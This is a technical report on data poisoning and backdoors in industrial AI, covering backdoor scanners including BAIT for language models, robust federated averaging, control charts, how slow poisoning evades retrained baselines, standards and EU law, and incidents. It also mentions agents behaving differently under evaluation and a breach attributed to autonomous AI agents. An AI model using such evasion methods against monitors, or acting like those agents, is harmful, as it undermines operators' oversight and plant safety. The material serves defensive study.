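| Android malware detectors | 1 | 120 | 0.99 |
| Detectors of malicious network traffic | 1 | 48 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | 1 | 12 | 1.00 |

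These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, because they come from the rounds in which it worked acceptably, and weaker teams scored as low as 0.61 in those rounds. None of the models monitored plant sensors. The closest equivalent is probably the network-traffic detector, which has the worst score in the table.

The perfect score for language models came from a test on only 12 models, some clean and the rest with backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators then tried the four best scanners on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. Some scores dropped sharply, in the worst case to about the level of guessing. Weaker backdoors made much less difference in a test on question-answering models, where the median loss of AUC was under 0.05. An attacker who gets many attempts may be satisfied with an unreliable backdoor, so the drop in scores on language models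 shows a serious gap in detection.

BAIT, one of the scanners with a perfect score, looks for the fixed sentence that a backdoored language model has often learned to produce. Given the first word of that sentence, the model continues with unusual certainty, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries each item in the model's vocabulary as a possible first word and checks how certain the continuation is. In its developers' tests on 125 models, it had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods they had adapted to the task. It should work less well on a backdoor that produces random gibberish, because there is no fixed sentence to find. It also can't scan a vibration model that outputs a single number.

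False positives were a problem throughout TrojAI. A clean model can learn a shortcut, such as associating cows with grass, that behaves much like a backdoor. Some scanners also overfitted to one round's models and were very sensitive to details such as how long a model had trained. Reese and colleagues found that large networks doing simple tasks had more room to hide a backdoor, which gives plants a reason to avoid using a bigger model than they need.

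A plant's sensor models are often small enough to retrain in minutes, so engineers could train 100 clean copies and 100 with planted backdoors and use them as the reference set for weight analysis. TrojAI's results suggest this is worth trying, but engineers can't predict from them how well it would work.

Operators can also screen each input while the model is in use. One TrojAI team trained a network to compare a street-sign classifier's internal activity on a new picture with its activity on reference pictures. The network correctly judged whether pictures contained a trigger 81% of the time with one reference picture and 90% with 300. Removing a known backdoor is harder. After simple pruning, which deletes some of a network's connections, backdoors still worked 24% of the time and clean models were right only 51% of the time. Better methods did much less damage, but Reese and colleagues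 still call complete removal an unsolved problem. A plant that finds a backdoor should therefore go back to an earlier model or retrain from data it trusts.

### Robust averaging of federated updates

In federated learning, the server compares each site's update with those from the other sites. It can take the median of the updates instead of the average, or drop the highest and lowest values before averaging (a trimmed average). It may also cap the size of each update.

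Suppose ten pumping stations train a shared detector, and an intruder controls one of them. For one of the detector's weights, the other nine stations send changes of 0.02, 0.04 and so on up to 0.18.

| Tenth station's change | Plain average | Median | Average without the highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.10 (typical) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| −10.90 | −1.00 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

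The median and the trimmed average make the huge update no more harmful than a modest one. But the intruder can still move the result by 0.01 in every round. Over 50 rounds, this could add up to 0.5, although the honest stations' later updates would pull the weight partway back.

These methods also assume that most sites are honest. Two intruders would defeat the trimmed average in this example, and five would defeat the median. If the server gives more influence to stations that report more records, one intruder can gain a majority of the influence by reporting enough of them.

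The main drawback is that the server may discard honest updates because they are unusual. If only one station has an old pump, its updates will differ from the others, and the server may discard what that station has learned about old pumps. Privacy measures can also make this filtering harder. For federated training, NSA recommends secure multi-party computation, which lets the sites combine their updates without revealing them. If the system calculates only a total, the server can't take a median because it doesn't have the individual updates. The secure calculation could in principle include the median, but this takes more computing.

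### Monitoring a model's outputs

Plant operators can also monitor a model's output for changes. Suppose an anomaly detector's average daily score is normally 20, with a standard deviation of 2. After retraining on poisoned data, the detector becomes less sensitive and the average falls to 18, a sustained shift of one standard deviation.

A three-sigma control chart raises an alarm when a score is more than three standard deviations from normal, here below 14 or above 26. With the average at 18, the lower limit is still two standard deviations away, so a score falls below it on only about 2.3% of days. The alarm therefore takes about 44 days on average (1 ÷ 0.023).

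A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations instead of judging each day separately. For a fall in the score, the sum S is

S today = max(0, S yesterday + (20 − today's score) ÷ 2 − k),

and the chart raises an alarm when S exceeds h. A second sum does the same for increases. The allowance k, usually 0.5, stops ordinary variation from building up. With an average score of 18, a typical day adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so S reaches an h of 5 in about 10 days.

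| Sustained shift | Average readings until alarm, three-sigma chart | Average readings until alarm, CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None (a false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 155 | 38 |
| 1 standard deviation | 44 | 10 |
| 2 standard deviations | 6 | 4 |
| 3 standard deviations | 2 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM detects small shifts much faster and gives slightly fewer false alarms, while the three-sigma chart detects very large shifts slightly faster, so it makes sense to run both. The figures assume that readings are normally distributed and independent. One-second readings from a tank are not independent, because each is almost the same as the last, so engineers should chart hourly or daily averages.

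Neither chart will show a backdoor until someone uses the trigger. They may also fail to show poisoning meant to hide one particular attack, as in the experiments by Kravchik and colleagues, because the detector's daily scores could still look normal. The plant should therefore also chart how many of a fixed set of past failures and simulated attacks the model detects. Even then, the set could easily omit the attack that the poisoning was meant to hide.

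### When retraining moves the baseline

The charts above compare each score with a normal value of 20. Many systems recalculate this value whenever they retrain the model, which a patient attacker can exploit.

Suppose the poisoning lowers the score by 0.05 standard deviations (0.1 points) a day. Each week the system retrains, sets the baseline to the previous week's average and restarts the CUSUM. On the first day of a week, the score is 0.2 standard deviations below the baseline, and by the seventh day it is 0.5 below. Since the allowance is also 0.5, the sum does not tend to grow, and only a chance run of low scores would set off an alarm. After 20 weeks, the score has fallen by seven standard deviations, from 20 to 6.

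If the chart instead keeps the original baseline of 20, the fall exceeds the allowance after day 10. Ignoring random variation, the sum passes 5 on about day 24, when the score has fallen only to 17.6.

Retraining at less predictable times slows a poisoning attack but doesn't prevent it. Kravchik and colleagues point out that an attacker who doesn't know the schedule can estimate the longest interval between retrainings and space out the false readings accordingly.

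A plant can keep two baselines, one that is updated with retraining to catch sudden faults and one that stays fixed to catch slow change. The fixed baseline will eventually trigger alarms for normal wear and new equipment too. Engineers should update it only after they have found the cause of the change, and should record who approved the update.

### Telling poisoning from drift

The NSA says that gradual change behind such an alarm is more likely to be drift, while abrupt and dramatic change is more likely to come from an attacker, because intruders often want a quick and significant effect.

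This rule works poorly against slow poisoning. The online attacks that Kravchik and colleagues tested had to be gradual to avoid alarms. Engineers following the rule would probably classify such an attack as drift and retrain on the recent data, as the attacker intends.

Abrupt changes often have innocent causes. One of the agencies' examples of drift is a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, which multiplies every value by 1.6.

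| | Innocent cause | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual change | Scale builds up in a pipe | False readings move a little further before each retraining |
| Abrupt change | The plant fits a new pump | An intruder replaces the model or adds attack records to the archive |

The rule might still be true as a statement about probabilities. Suppose a plant investigates 61 gradual changes and 39 abrupt ones, and one of each kind is an attack. An abrupt change is more likely to be an attack (1 in 39) than a gradual one (1 in 61), but the difference is far too small to justify ignoring gradual changes.

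Looking for the cause of unusual data gives better evidence. A new pump, for example, should appear in the maintenance records and affect flow, pressure and power consumption together. If only one sensor's readings have changed, the sensor may be faulty or someone may have falsified the readings, and a check with a hand-held instrument can show whether they are correct. The provenance log can show whether all the unusual records came through one account. None of these signs is conclusive. In a running plant, the controllers react to a false reading, so an attack on one sensor can soon change the readings of several others.

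Engineers can also train two models, one with the disputed data and one without, and test both on the fixed set of past failures. If the data reflect genuine drift, the model trained on them should perform better on recent operation and still detect old faults. If it now misses one kind of fault but performs normally on the rest, the plant should treat the data as suspect. Engineers have to run any such test before the routine retraining.

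### Independent sensors and digital twins

A second sensor is a useful reference only if the attacker can't change both sensors. Kravchik and colleagues argue that redundant sensors protect against faults but not against targeted attacks, because they usually share a location, a level of protection and a supplier. An attacker who can change one of two identical level sensors on the same cable can probably change the other. A pressure gauge from another manufacturer, connected to a separate network, would be a much better check on a tank's level.

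A digital twin can provide a reference for many sensors at once by predicting what each should read. *Cyber-Resilient Digital Twins* (Homaei, Khazrak and colleagues, preprint, March 2026) combines a twin with a second network that analyses the prediction errors. The twin predicts the next readings from the previous ten, and its training penalises predictions in which the water flowing in and out of a tank doesn't match the change in level. The second network uses 50 consecutive sets of errors to classify the plant as operating normally, under attack in one part, or under attack in several parts.

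On SWaT, the false-alarm rate was 44% lower than that of TranAD, the best of four rival detectors. The table's last row converts the rates into time.

| | TranAD | Twin | Twin with a stricter alarm setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 5.9% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| F1 score | 0.819 | 0.894 | 0.874 |
| Average time to detect an attack | 69 seconds | 44 seconds | 56 seconds |
| Time in false alarm per day | 85 minutes | 48 minutes | 16 minutes |

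Homaei and colleagues say that industrial operation needs a false-alarm rate below 1%, so even the stricter setting, at 1.1%, narrowly misses their standard. They also report 9.5 minutes of false alarms a day for this setting, which doesn't match that rate. In the worst hour, when set points changed between shifts, the rate reached 8.7%.

The comparison also favours the twin, as the researchers acknowledge. The rival networks had been trained only to separate normal from abnormal data. The researchers froze them and added a simple classifier to sort the attacks into types, but they had trained their own system for that task. The division of the data also needs more explanation. A time-ordered split that puts 80% of the 11-day SWaT recording into training would include almost two of the four attack days, yet the researchers say they trained only on normal data and report results for all 36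 attacks.

In the most informative test, removing the water-balance rule from the system doubled its false-alarm rate to 6.7% and lowered its F1 score to 0.853. This supports using physical laws as a reference, even if the system's advantage over other detectors turns out to be smaller than 44%.

When attackers knew the system and could make moderate changes to its inputs, three of the 36 attacks evaded detection under the stronger of two methods. With larger changes, eight did. Homaei and colleagues accept that someone who controlled every PLC could satisfy all the balance equations, but they consider such access very unlikely.

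These tests concern false live readings. The method assumes clean training data, so the tests don't measure whether it would detect a poisoned archive. A plant also can't avoid the need for clean data by using a twin trained elsewhere. The system had a false-alarm rate of 18.3% when it was trained on SWaT and applied unchanged to the WADI water network. Fine-tuning on a tenth of WADI's normal data reduced this to 8.9%, still about twice the rate of a system trained fully on WADI.

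### False alarms when attacks are rare

Even a low false-alarm rate produces a lot of false alarms, because nearly all of a plant's operation is normal. Suppose a plant suffers one ten-minute attack a year. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the share of minutes under attack, b, is about 0.000019. If a detector catches a share r of those minutes and wrongly flags a share f of the normal ones, the share of its alarms that are real is

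r × b ÷ (r × b + f × (1 − b)).

The table applies this to the three false-alarm rates from the digital-twin study, with r at 85% throughout. It assumes that a false alarm lasts five minutes on average and takes 20 minutes to investigate.

| False-alarm rate | Minutes of false alarm a year | Share of alarm minutes that are real | Time spent on false alarms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9% | 31,000 | 0.03% | 2,070 hours |
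| 3.3% | 17,300 | 0.05% | 1,160 hours |
| 1.1% | 5,800 | 0.15% | 385 hours |

Cutting false alarms by 44% saves about 900 hours of work a year. But more than 99.9% of the remaining alarm time is still false, and operators who have investigated thousands of false alarms may well dismiss a real one. Half of the alarm time would be real only if the detector produced no more than about nine minutes of false alarms a year.

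Many detectors reduce false alarms by waiting until the error has stayed above the threshold for a whole window, such as ten readings in a row. This removes brief spikes, but a single low error within the window also prevents a genuine alarm. Another method is to raise an alarm only when two detectors agree. If each has a false-alarm rate of 1.1% and their errors are independent, they will both raise false alarms at the same time for only about 64 minutes a year. But if each independently catches 85% of attack minutes, together they catch only 72%. In practice, their errors won't be fully independent, because a change of set point can cause errors in both.

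In the experiments by Kravchik and colleagues, the paired detectors that slowed poisoning used the opposite rule, in which either detector could raise the alarm. This makes the pair harder to poison but produces false alarms from both detectors. A plant could hold data back from retraining when either detector raises an alarm, since a false alarm does little harm there, and call an operator only when both do.

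Backdoor scanners can also raise mostly false alarms when backdoors are rare. Suppose ten of every 1,000 models on the market have a backdoor, and a scanner catches 85% of those but wrongly flags 15% of clean models. It will flag about 157 models, of which only eight or nine have a backdoor. False alarms are less of a problem here than for a live detector, because a plant buys few models and can spend several days checking each one that the scanner flags.

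## Official guidance, standards and law

Since 2025, government agencies and standards bodies have published a lot of advice on poisoning and tampering, but they almost always leave the plant to decide how many false alarms to accept, how far a model's scores may shift before it blocks a release, and how often to attack its own systems. The advice is expert judgement, rarely supported by cited experiments on industrial models, though some of it comes from intelligence agencies, which may know of unpublished attacks. Most of the advice is voluntary. Three EU regulations are binding, but most of their relevant duties have yet to take effect.

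### Data security

The NSA and five partner agencies wrote their May 2025 guidance for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including owners of critical infrastructure. They recommend ten practices, and the table shows how these apply to the generator's failure predictor.

| Practice | For the failure predictor |
|---|---|
| Use reliable sources and track where data came from | Record the sensor or technician's account behind each training value |
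| Verify integrity in storage and transport | Hash the historian export and check it before training |
| Sign revisions | An engineer who corrects a label signs the new version |
| Use trusted infrastructure | Train on an isolated server that verifies every connection |
| Classify data and control access | Protect predictions as strictly as the readings behind them |
| Encrypt data | Use AES-256, a standard encryption method |
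| Store data securely | Use devices that meet FIPS 140-3, a US standard for encryption hardware and software |
| Use privacy-preserving techniques | Mask technicians' names in repair records |
| Delete data securely | Erase drives before reusing them |
| Keep assessing risks | Review the list of threats as the system changes |

The first three practices and access control provide most of the protection against poisoning. Encryption mainly keeps data secret and does not correct false readings.

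The agencies then discuss the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and drift. They suggest that buyers require formal certification that a dataset or model is free from known compromised data. This certification has limited value because it covers only known compromises, so a provider that had never checked for poisoned data could honestly sign it.

The NSA also advises adding clean training data to outnumber poisoned examples, provided the poisoned ones are few. Later results from Souly and colleagues make this doubtful for language models.

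The most concrete figures in the guidance come from 2023 research on web data, including an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia. These figures are of little use for judging the risk to a plant's own data historian, which the public can't edit.

The agencies also consider verification and validation necessary each time new data or user feedback enters a model, which for the generator means 12 times a year. A detector retrained daily would need them daily, so the plant would have to automate most of the work.

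### AI in operational technology

The December 2025 principles from CISA and eight other agencies deal directly with industrial plants. The agencies tell owners to understand AI, consider whether each use is justified, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes. They received contributions from BP, Australian infrastructure operators and five technology companies, including the security firms Darktrace and Nozomi Networks. The agencies cite other guidance and standards but give no experimental results, and their only performance figures are for a fictional generator project.

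Owners should first ask whether an established technology would do the job. When it announced the principles, NSA (2025) advised them to integrate AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks. Choosing an established technology removes some threats altogether, since a fixed inspection schedule, for example, has no training data to poison.

For a maintenance model that can only read plant data, CISA recommends logging every input and output with a timestamp, charting predictions to find outliers, restricting network connections and red teaming regularly. The AI should have its own identity in the logs so that investigators can tell whether the model or a technician opened a work order.

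The agencies want owners to update threat models regularly to cover data poisoning and adversarial inputs. They also want them to maintain a known good state, or thresholds for safe behaviour, so that staff know when to restore a system from backup. But if an attacker has been falsifying readings for 20 weeks, last month's backup is poisoned too, so the plant needs older copies and a trusted test set to find the most recent clean one.

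The agencies suggest returning to non-AI control when a model's outputs fall below a performance or safety threshold. They also suggest that incident plans include ways to bypass or replace the AI. These measures work only if people can still run the equipment. CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI can erode manual skills, and suggests training staff to check the AI's outputs against other sensors and their own senses.

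The agencies favour explainable models but call it an open question whether the available tools are adequate for OT. They advise that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions, but this advice is not binding. CISA states in the disclaimer that the document imposes no requirements and that any action taken under it is voluntary. Claims on unofficial websites that CISA has a mandatory baseline for AI therefore need confirmation from CISA.

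CISA also notes that international technical standards for AI are broadly designed for IT environments. It points owners to documents from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) but tells them to evaluate whether these suit operational technology (OT).

### The European standard and the UK code

Five days after those principles appeared, ETSI adopted one of those documents as a full European standard, EN 304 223. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (ETSI, 2025) covers an AI system from design to disposal. It is based on a specification that ETSI (2025) published in April, which had 13 core principles divided into 72 more detailed ones.

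The UK government published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. The trade association techUK says in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* that the European standard builds on this code and on earlier guidelines from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and CISA. ETSI's text contains a stray reference to "the voluntary Code".

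National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting ones. That makes it a national standard across much of Europe, but not a law. The Estonian standards body EVS (2025) links it to no EU directive or regulation in its catalogue, which suggests a firm can't use it on its own as formal proof of complying with one.

Whether a provision uses "shall" or "should" matters a great deal for poisoning. A firm that claims to conform must carry out every "shall" provision, while "should" provisions are recommendations.

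| Topic | Required ("shall") | Recommended ("should") |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Analyse threats, and do so again when a setting is added or changed | Cover poisoning and other AI-specific attacks; review regularly |
| Data and models | Check and clean data; publish hashes of model components; document how public training data was obtained | Record the source address and time for each item of public data |
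| Testing | Test before release and again before deployment | Use independent testers; treat a major update as a new model |
| Detection | Log system and user actions | Analyse the logs for drift, poisoning and other anomalies |
| Response | Write, test and maintain incident and recovery plans | Make sure that a known good state can be restored |

An operator could therefore conform without ever examining its logs for signs of poisoning. But ETSI also requires developers and operators to make systems that withstand adversarial attacks, and it counts poisoning as one. The standard contains no measure of "withstand". An auditor would probably accept the small loss of accuracy that contaminated data caused in the PCA detector and reject the collapse of LOF, but the standard doesn't say where the line falls. (ETSI has a separate specification on assessing conformity, TS 104 216.)

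The requirement to document public training data is more practical. ETSI observes that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. If they have recorded each web address and download time, they can check whether a newly reported attack affected the data they used.

ETSI recommends monitoring for both sudden and gradual changes in performance, which is safer than relying on NSA's rule of thumb about drift.

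Other provisions fit a plant less well. ETSI requires developers to keep non-public training data only in training and development environments. A plant's training data are copies of readings that remain in its historian, where operators need them. The plant could apply the rule to the exported, labelled dataset, but would have to work out that interpretation itself.

### AI agents and zero trust

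In May 2026, CISA and its partner agencies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a guide to AI agents (ASD's ACSC, 2026). The agencies wrote it for IT environments and refer readers to the December principles for AI governance in OT. ASD's ACSC, the Australian Cyber Security Centre, also wrote the supply-chain guidance on third-party AI.

One of their invented scenarios could easily happen to a firm that automates its purchasing. An organisation gives an agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts so that it can approve purchases and deal with vendors. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's privileges, and then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because every action comes from a trusted account.

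ASD's ACSC advises organisations to restrict agents to low-risk tasks, model the threats with up-to-date catalogues such as ATLAS, and test agents in an isolated environment before use. Red teams should look for loopholes and unintended behaviour, and might test several agents together. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval. Agents should stop and ask when they are uncertain, and should be unable to alter their logs. Staff should be able to roll back the agents' software to an earlier version.

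The agencies say reliable validation is "nearly impossible" because existing evaluations only partly reflect real conditions and can give different results after small changes in wording. Agents may also behave differently when someone is evaluating them. A clean red-team result is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe, so there is good reason to keep its permissions narrow even after it passes.

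Restricting permissions is also central to zero trust, in which defenders assume that an intruder is already inside and continuously verify each user, device and connection. In April 2026, CISA and four other US government bodies published *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (CISA, 2026), mainly for federal organisations. They say that applying IT-style zero trust wholesale to OT is neither reasonable nor feasible. Owners can't scan many older devices or run routine penetration tests on them without risking an outage, and the devices often log very little.

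These limits make the December advice harder to follow. A plant can log everything that enters and leaves an AI server, but an old controller may keep no record of who changed a reading before it reached the server.

NSA followed with a zero-trust sheet for OT around the start of October 2026, aimed mainly at owners of defence and national security systems. ExecutiveGov reports that NSA thinks AI both introduces new weaknesses into OT and speeds up attackers. The same article mentions an executive order of 29 September that tells US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order covers the same technologies, so future US guidance on even a small vibration model may use the new term.

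Like zoning, zero trust would do little about a technician who signs in correctly and enters a false repair record.

### Binding law in the European Union

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) explicitly addresses poisoning. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, the systems must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that manipulate training data, pre-trained components or inputs. For systems that keep learning in use, providers must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs affect later inputs.

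Much industrial AI falls outside Article 15 because it isn't high-risk under the Act. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A model that only schedules maintenance or forecasts demand usually wouldn't qualify. The Act's recitals also exclude components used solely for cybersecurity. An anomaly detector that a water company installs only to catch intruders could therefore fall outside Article 15, even though researchers have shown how to poison such detectors.

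Article 15 is not yet binding because the start of the high-risk duties, originally due in August 2026, has been postponed. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment in force since 27 July moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as utilities, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

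Most of these duties fall on providers, who develop a system or put it on the market. But ETSI notes that an operator can also count as a provider if it changes the system. A utility that plans to retrain a safety model it bought should first check whether this applies.

The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental and intentional corruption, and their machines must record evidence of changes to that software or its configuration. If someone raised the alarm threshold in a model that performs a safety function, the machine should record the change. Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. An independent body must assess machine-learning safety components whose behaviour can evolve.

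The Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) covers most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, including many PLCs. Manufacturers must protect data, commands, programs and settings against unauthorised changes, test their products' security regularly and fix vulnerabilities. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in a product. Most other duties begin on 11 December 2027. The Act protects a plant better against a tampered update than against poisoned records, because the records belong to the plant, not the product.

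The dates for machinery and cyber resilience come from the regulations as the EU originally adopted them. The EU has already postponed the AI Act's duties, so firms should check the current consolidated texts. Machine builders in particular need to confirm which of their obligations fall under the amended AI Act and which fall under the Machinery Regulation.

### The documents compared

| Document | Audience | Threat modelling | Testing | Detection | Response | Legal force |
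|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA, data security (2025) | AI users, including infrastructure owners | At the design stage | Whenever new data enters the model | Hashes, data screening, performance monitoring | Stop training and audit the data | Guidance |
| CISA, AI in OT (2025) | Infrastructure owners | Regular updates covering poisoning | Test systems first; regular red teaming | Logged inputs and outputs; anomaly detection | Restore a good state; return to non-AI control | Voluntary |
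| ETSI, EN 304 223 (2025) | Developers, operators, data custodians | Required | Required before release and deployment | Logging required, analysis recommended | Tested incident and recovery plans | Standard; binding only through a contract or law |
| UK code (2025) | Broadly as ETSI | Broadly as ETSI | Broadly as ETSI | Broadly as ETSI | Broadly as ETSI | Voluntary |
| ASD's ACSC, AI agents (2026) | Developers, vendors, operators | Before deployment, with current catalogues | Isolated tests and red teaming | Monitoring of actions, tools and privileges | Stop, ask a person, roll back | Guidance |
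| CISA, zero trust (2026) | Federal and other OT owners | Includes physical consequences | Warns of risk to uptime | Comparison with baselines or specifications | Containment, restoration, integrity checks | Guidance |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Mainly providers of high-risk AI | Not specified | No particular test | Poisoning and evasion, where appropriate | Respond to and resolve attacks | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
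| Machinery Regulation | Mainly manufacturers | Risk assessment | Independent assessment of some learning safety components | Records of software changes | Safe control despite foreseeable attacks | Binding from January 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Mainly manufacturers | Cybersecurity risk assessment | Regular security tests | Reports of corrupted data and programs | Early warning within 24 hours; fixes | Reporting binding since September 2026; most of the rest from December 2027 |

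### Thresholds, test intervals and pass criteria

The documents are most precise about requirements that a computer can check as met or not met. NSA names encryption standards and gives one clear pass criterion, the training database's certificate check. If the database fails, the team must abort the run. The Cyber Resilience Act sets a deadline in hours.

The guidance is much vaguer about how a model should perform. None of NSA, CISA, ETSI or ASD's ACSC says how much accuracy a poisoned model may lose, how many attacks a detector must catch or how many months may pass between red-team exercises. They usually say "regularly" or "continuously" instead. In the fictional generator project, CISA limits data collection to 80% of network bandwidth but asks only that false alarms be "rare".

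Some provisions call for checks after particular events instead of at fixed intervals. NSA calls for checks when new data enters a model, and ETSI calls for a new threat analysis when somebody changes a setting. This suits AI better than an annual test, because one plant may retrain a model every night while another leaves its model untouched for five years. An intruder's secret change wouldn't trigger a check, so a plant still needs some checks on fixed dates.

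There is a good case for leaving numerical limits out of standards, because the same limit can suit one plant and be useless for another. Suppose a standard capped the false-alarm rate at 1%. The generator's predictor makes one prediction a day, so it would produce three or four false work orders a year, which planners could easily handle. A detector that scores a water plant every second would wrongly flag 864 seconds a day.

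Fixed numbers would also become outdated quickly. The NSA says prescribing exact methods for filtering out malicious training data is currently impractical because research is still under way. Attackers could also read a public standard and stay below its thresholds. If it required an investigation whenever recall fell by five percentage points, a careful attacker would try to lower recall by only four.

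However, a weak test can satisfy the same wording as a strong one. One plant might test its model on 30 past failures and another on 3,000. If neither model missed any, both plants could say they had tested successfully, although the second result is much stronger evidence. A buyer, insurer or regulator who saw only the statement of conformity couldn't tell the two results apart.

A standards body could narrow this gap without choosing the numbers itself. It could require each owner to write down the thresholds, test intervals and pass criteria before testing, explain them, and show them to an auditor along with the results. CISA already covers part of this by telling owners to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems.

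For the generator, such a record could fit on one page. As an illustration, the plant might release a new model only if it detects at least 57 of 60 past failures and misses none that the previous model caught. It might red-team the system once a year and whenever anyone gains permission to change labels, models or set points. If predictions stopped for three days, or hand-held vibration readings contradicted them twice in a month, planners would go back to fixed inspection dates. An auditor who thought 57 too low could challenge that specific threshold.

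## Incidents and surveys from working plants

There is little public evidence that attackers have used poisoned data or altered models against industry, although official guidance recommends that plants prepare for both. The overview in Kaspersky ICS CERT's *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026), a security company's review of published attack reports, mentions no case of anyone poisoning or tampering with a plant's AI model. The review covers only three months, and a confirmed case might instead appear in MITRE's ATLAS case studies or a public database of AI incidents. The closest parallels are attacks on simulation software, operators' screens and software suppliers, but none is a confirmed attack on an industrial model.

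### The nearest cases

The malware fast16 works much like a backdoor. Its core components date from 2005, but researchers at SentinelLabs uncovered it only about two decades later. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* describes how it spread through Windows networks and altered the results of engineering simulations without touching any machinery. Engineers saw no sign that anything was wrong. One of its mechanisms acted only when a simulated explosion compressed material to more than 30 g/cm³, a density that the uranium or plutonium in a nuclear weapon can reach.

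According to Security Boulevard's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* (2026), the possible targets of the fast16 malware included LS-DYNA, a simulation program with documented use in Iran's nuclear weapons programme. The malware could also make a second machine confirm a false simulation result. Kaspersky thinks attackers actually used fast16, because its developers kept adding support for new versions of the simulation software.

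A test on ordinary simulations would have missed fast16, just as a test without the trigger misses a backdoor. Repeating the calculation on a colleague's computer might also have missed it. To detect it, an engineer would have needed a computer outside the network or a physical experiment.

The fast16 malware changed the code of conventional programs, which did not use machine learning. Security Affairs' *Fast16* describes its driver, which ran deep in the operating system. Software at that level can control what other programs read from the disk, so a plant couldn't trust a hash calculated on an infected machine. An attacker who used this approach on an anomaly detector could change its alarms without editing the stored model or its training data.

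A more recent campaign resembles an evasion attack. Since at least March 2026, attackers with suspected links to Iran have connected to PLCs at US water, energy and government facilities. They used the manufacturer's own configuration software, copied project files and changed the data on operators' screens. Kaspersky describes the effect on people reading those screens and mentions no AI model, but a model that took its inputs from the same SCADA systems might have received the same false values.

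The supply-chain cases are closer to an attack on a model's vendor. From 8 April 2026, the official website of DAEMON Tools, a Windows utility, distributed installers containing a backdoor. The installers had valid digital signatures because the attackers had interfered with the developer's build environment. Kaspersky saw thousands of attempts to install further malware in more than 100 countries, but found a second backdoor on only about a dozen machines, some of them at manufacturers. The attackers apparently used the wide distribution to reach a few chosen targets.

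A vendor's model update could carry a backdoor into a plant in the same way, and a signature check wouldn't reveal it. Testers running the malicious installers on an isolated computer could have noticed them contacting an outside server, but a backdoor in a model's weights doesn't need to contact one.

Security researchers have also found model files in public repositories that run malicious code when loaded. These attacks target the computer that opens the file, and the model itself may still give accurate answers.

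In July 2026, intruders broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other organisations. They uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the company's data processing and ran code on one of its machines. From there they stole credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the whole campaign to an autonomous system of AI agents. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its models had been involved (Fortune, 2026).

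Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models, datasets or hosted applications, and verified that its published software packages were clean. The intruders did get into some internal datasets. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach writes that the company later reported no unauthorised code changes or software releases, but cautions that this doesn't prove the intruders lacked write access.

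The attackers in this breach used a dataset to exploit the software that processed it. A plant that imports a contractor's labelled data could be vulnerable both to this kind of attack and to data poisoning, which corrupts the model trained on the data. If Hugging Face had found altered models, plants that had recorded hashes of their downloads could have checked their copies in minutes.

### Rarity, detection and disclosure

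Attacks on industrial models may be rare. Waterfall Security Solutions, a security vendor, counted 57 cyberattacks with physical impact worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. If one such attack in 100 worked through an AI model, the chance of finding none among 57 would be 0.99⁵⁷, or about 56%. Even if investigators had ruled out a corrupted model in all 57 attacks, the true share could still be as high as about 5%.

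Attackers also have easier options than poisoning a model. The group that changed the operators' screens needed only an exposed PLC and ordinary software. Poisoning a detector first would have added weeks of work and might have failed.

Poor detection is another possible reason. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) reports on a SANS Institute survey of 696 practitioners, of whom 34% had an OT incident in the past year. Organisations caught only 41% of incidents within 24 hours, down from more than half in 2024 and 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026) reports that just 13% in the same survey claimed full visibility of an attack's stages across IT and OT.

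Those figures concern intrusions in general. Poisoning is probably harder to notice, and engineers who mistake it for drift may retrain the model and overwrite the corrupted version before anyone examines it. The public did not learn of fast16 for two decades, which shows that false calculations can escape notice for a long time.

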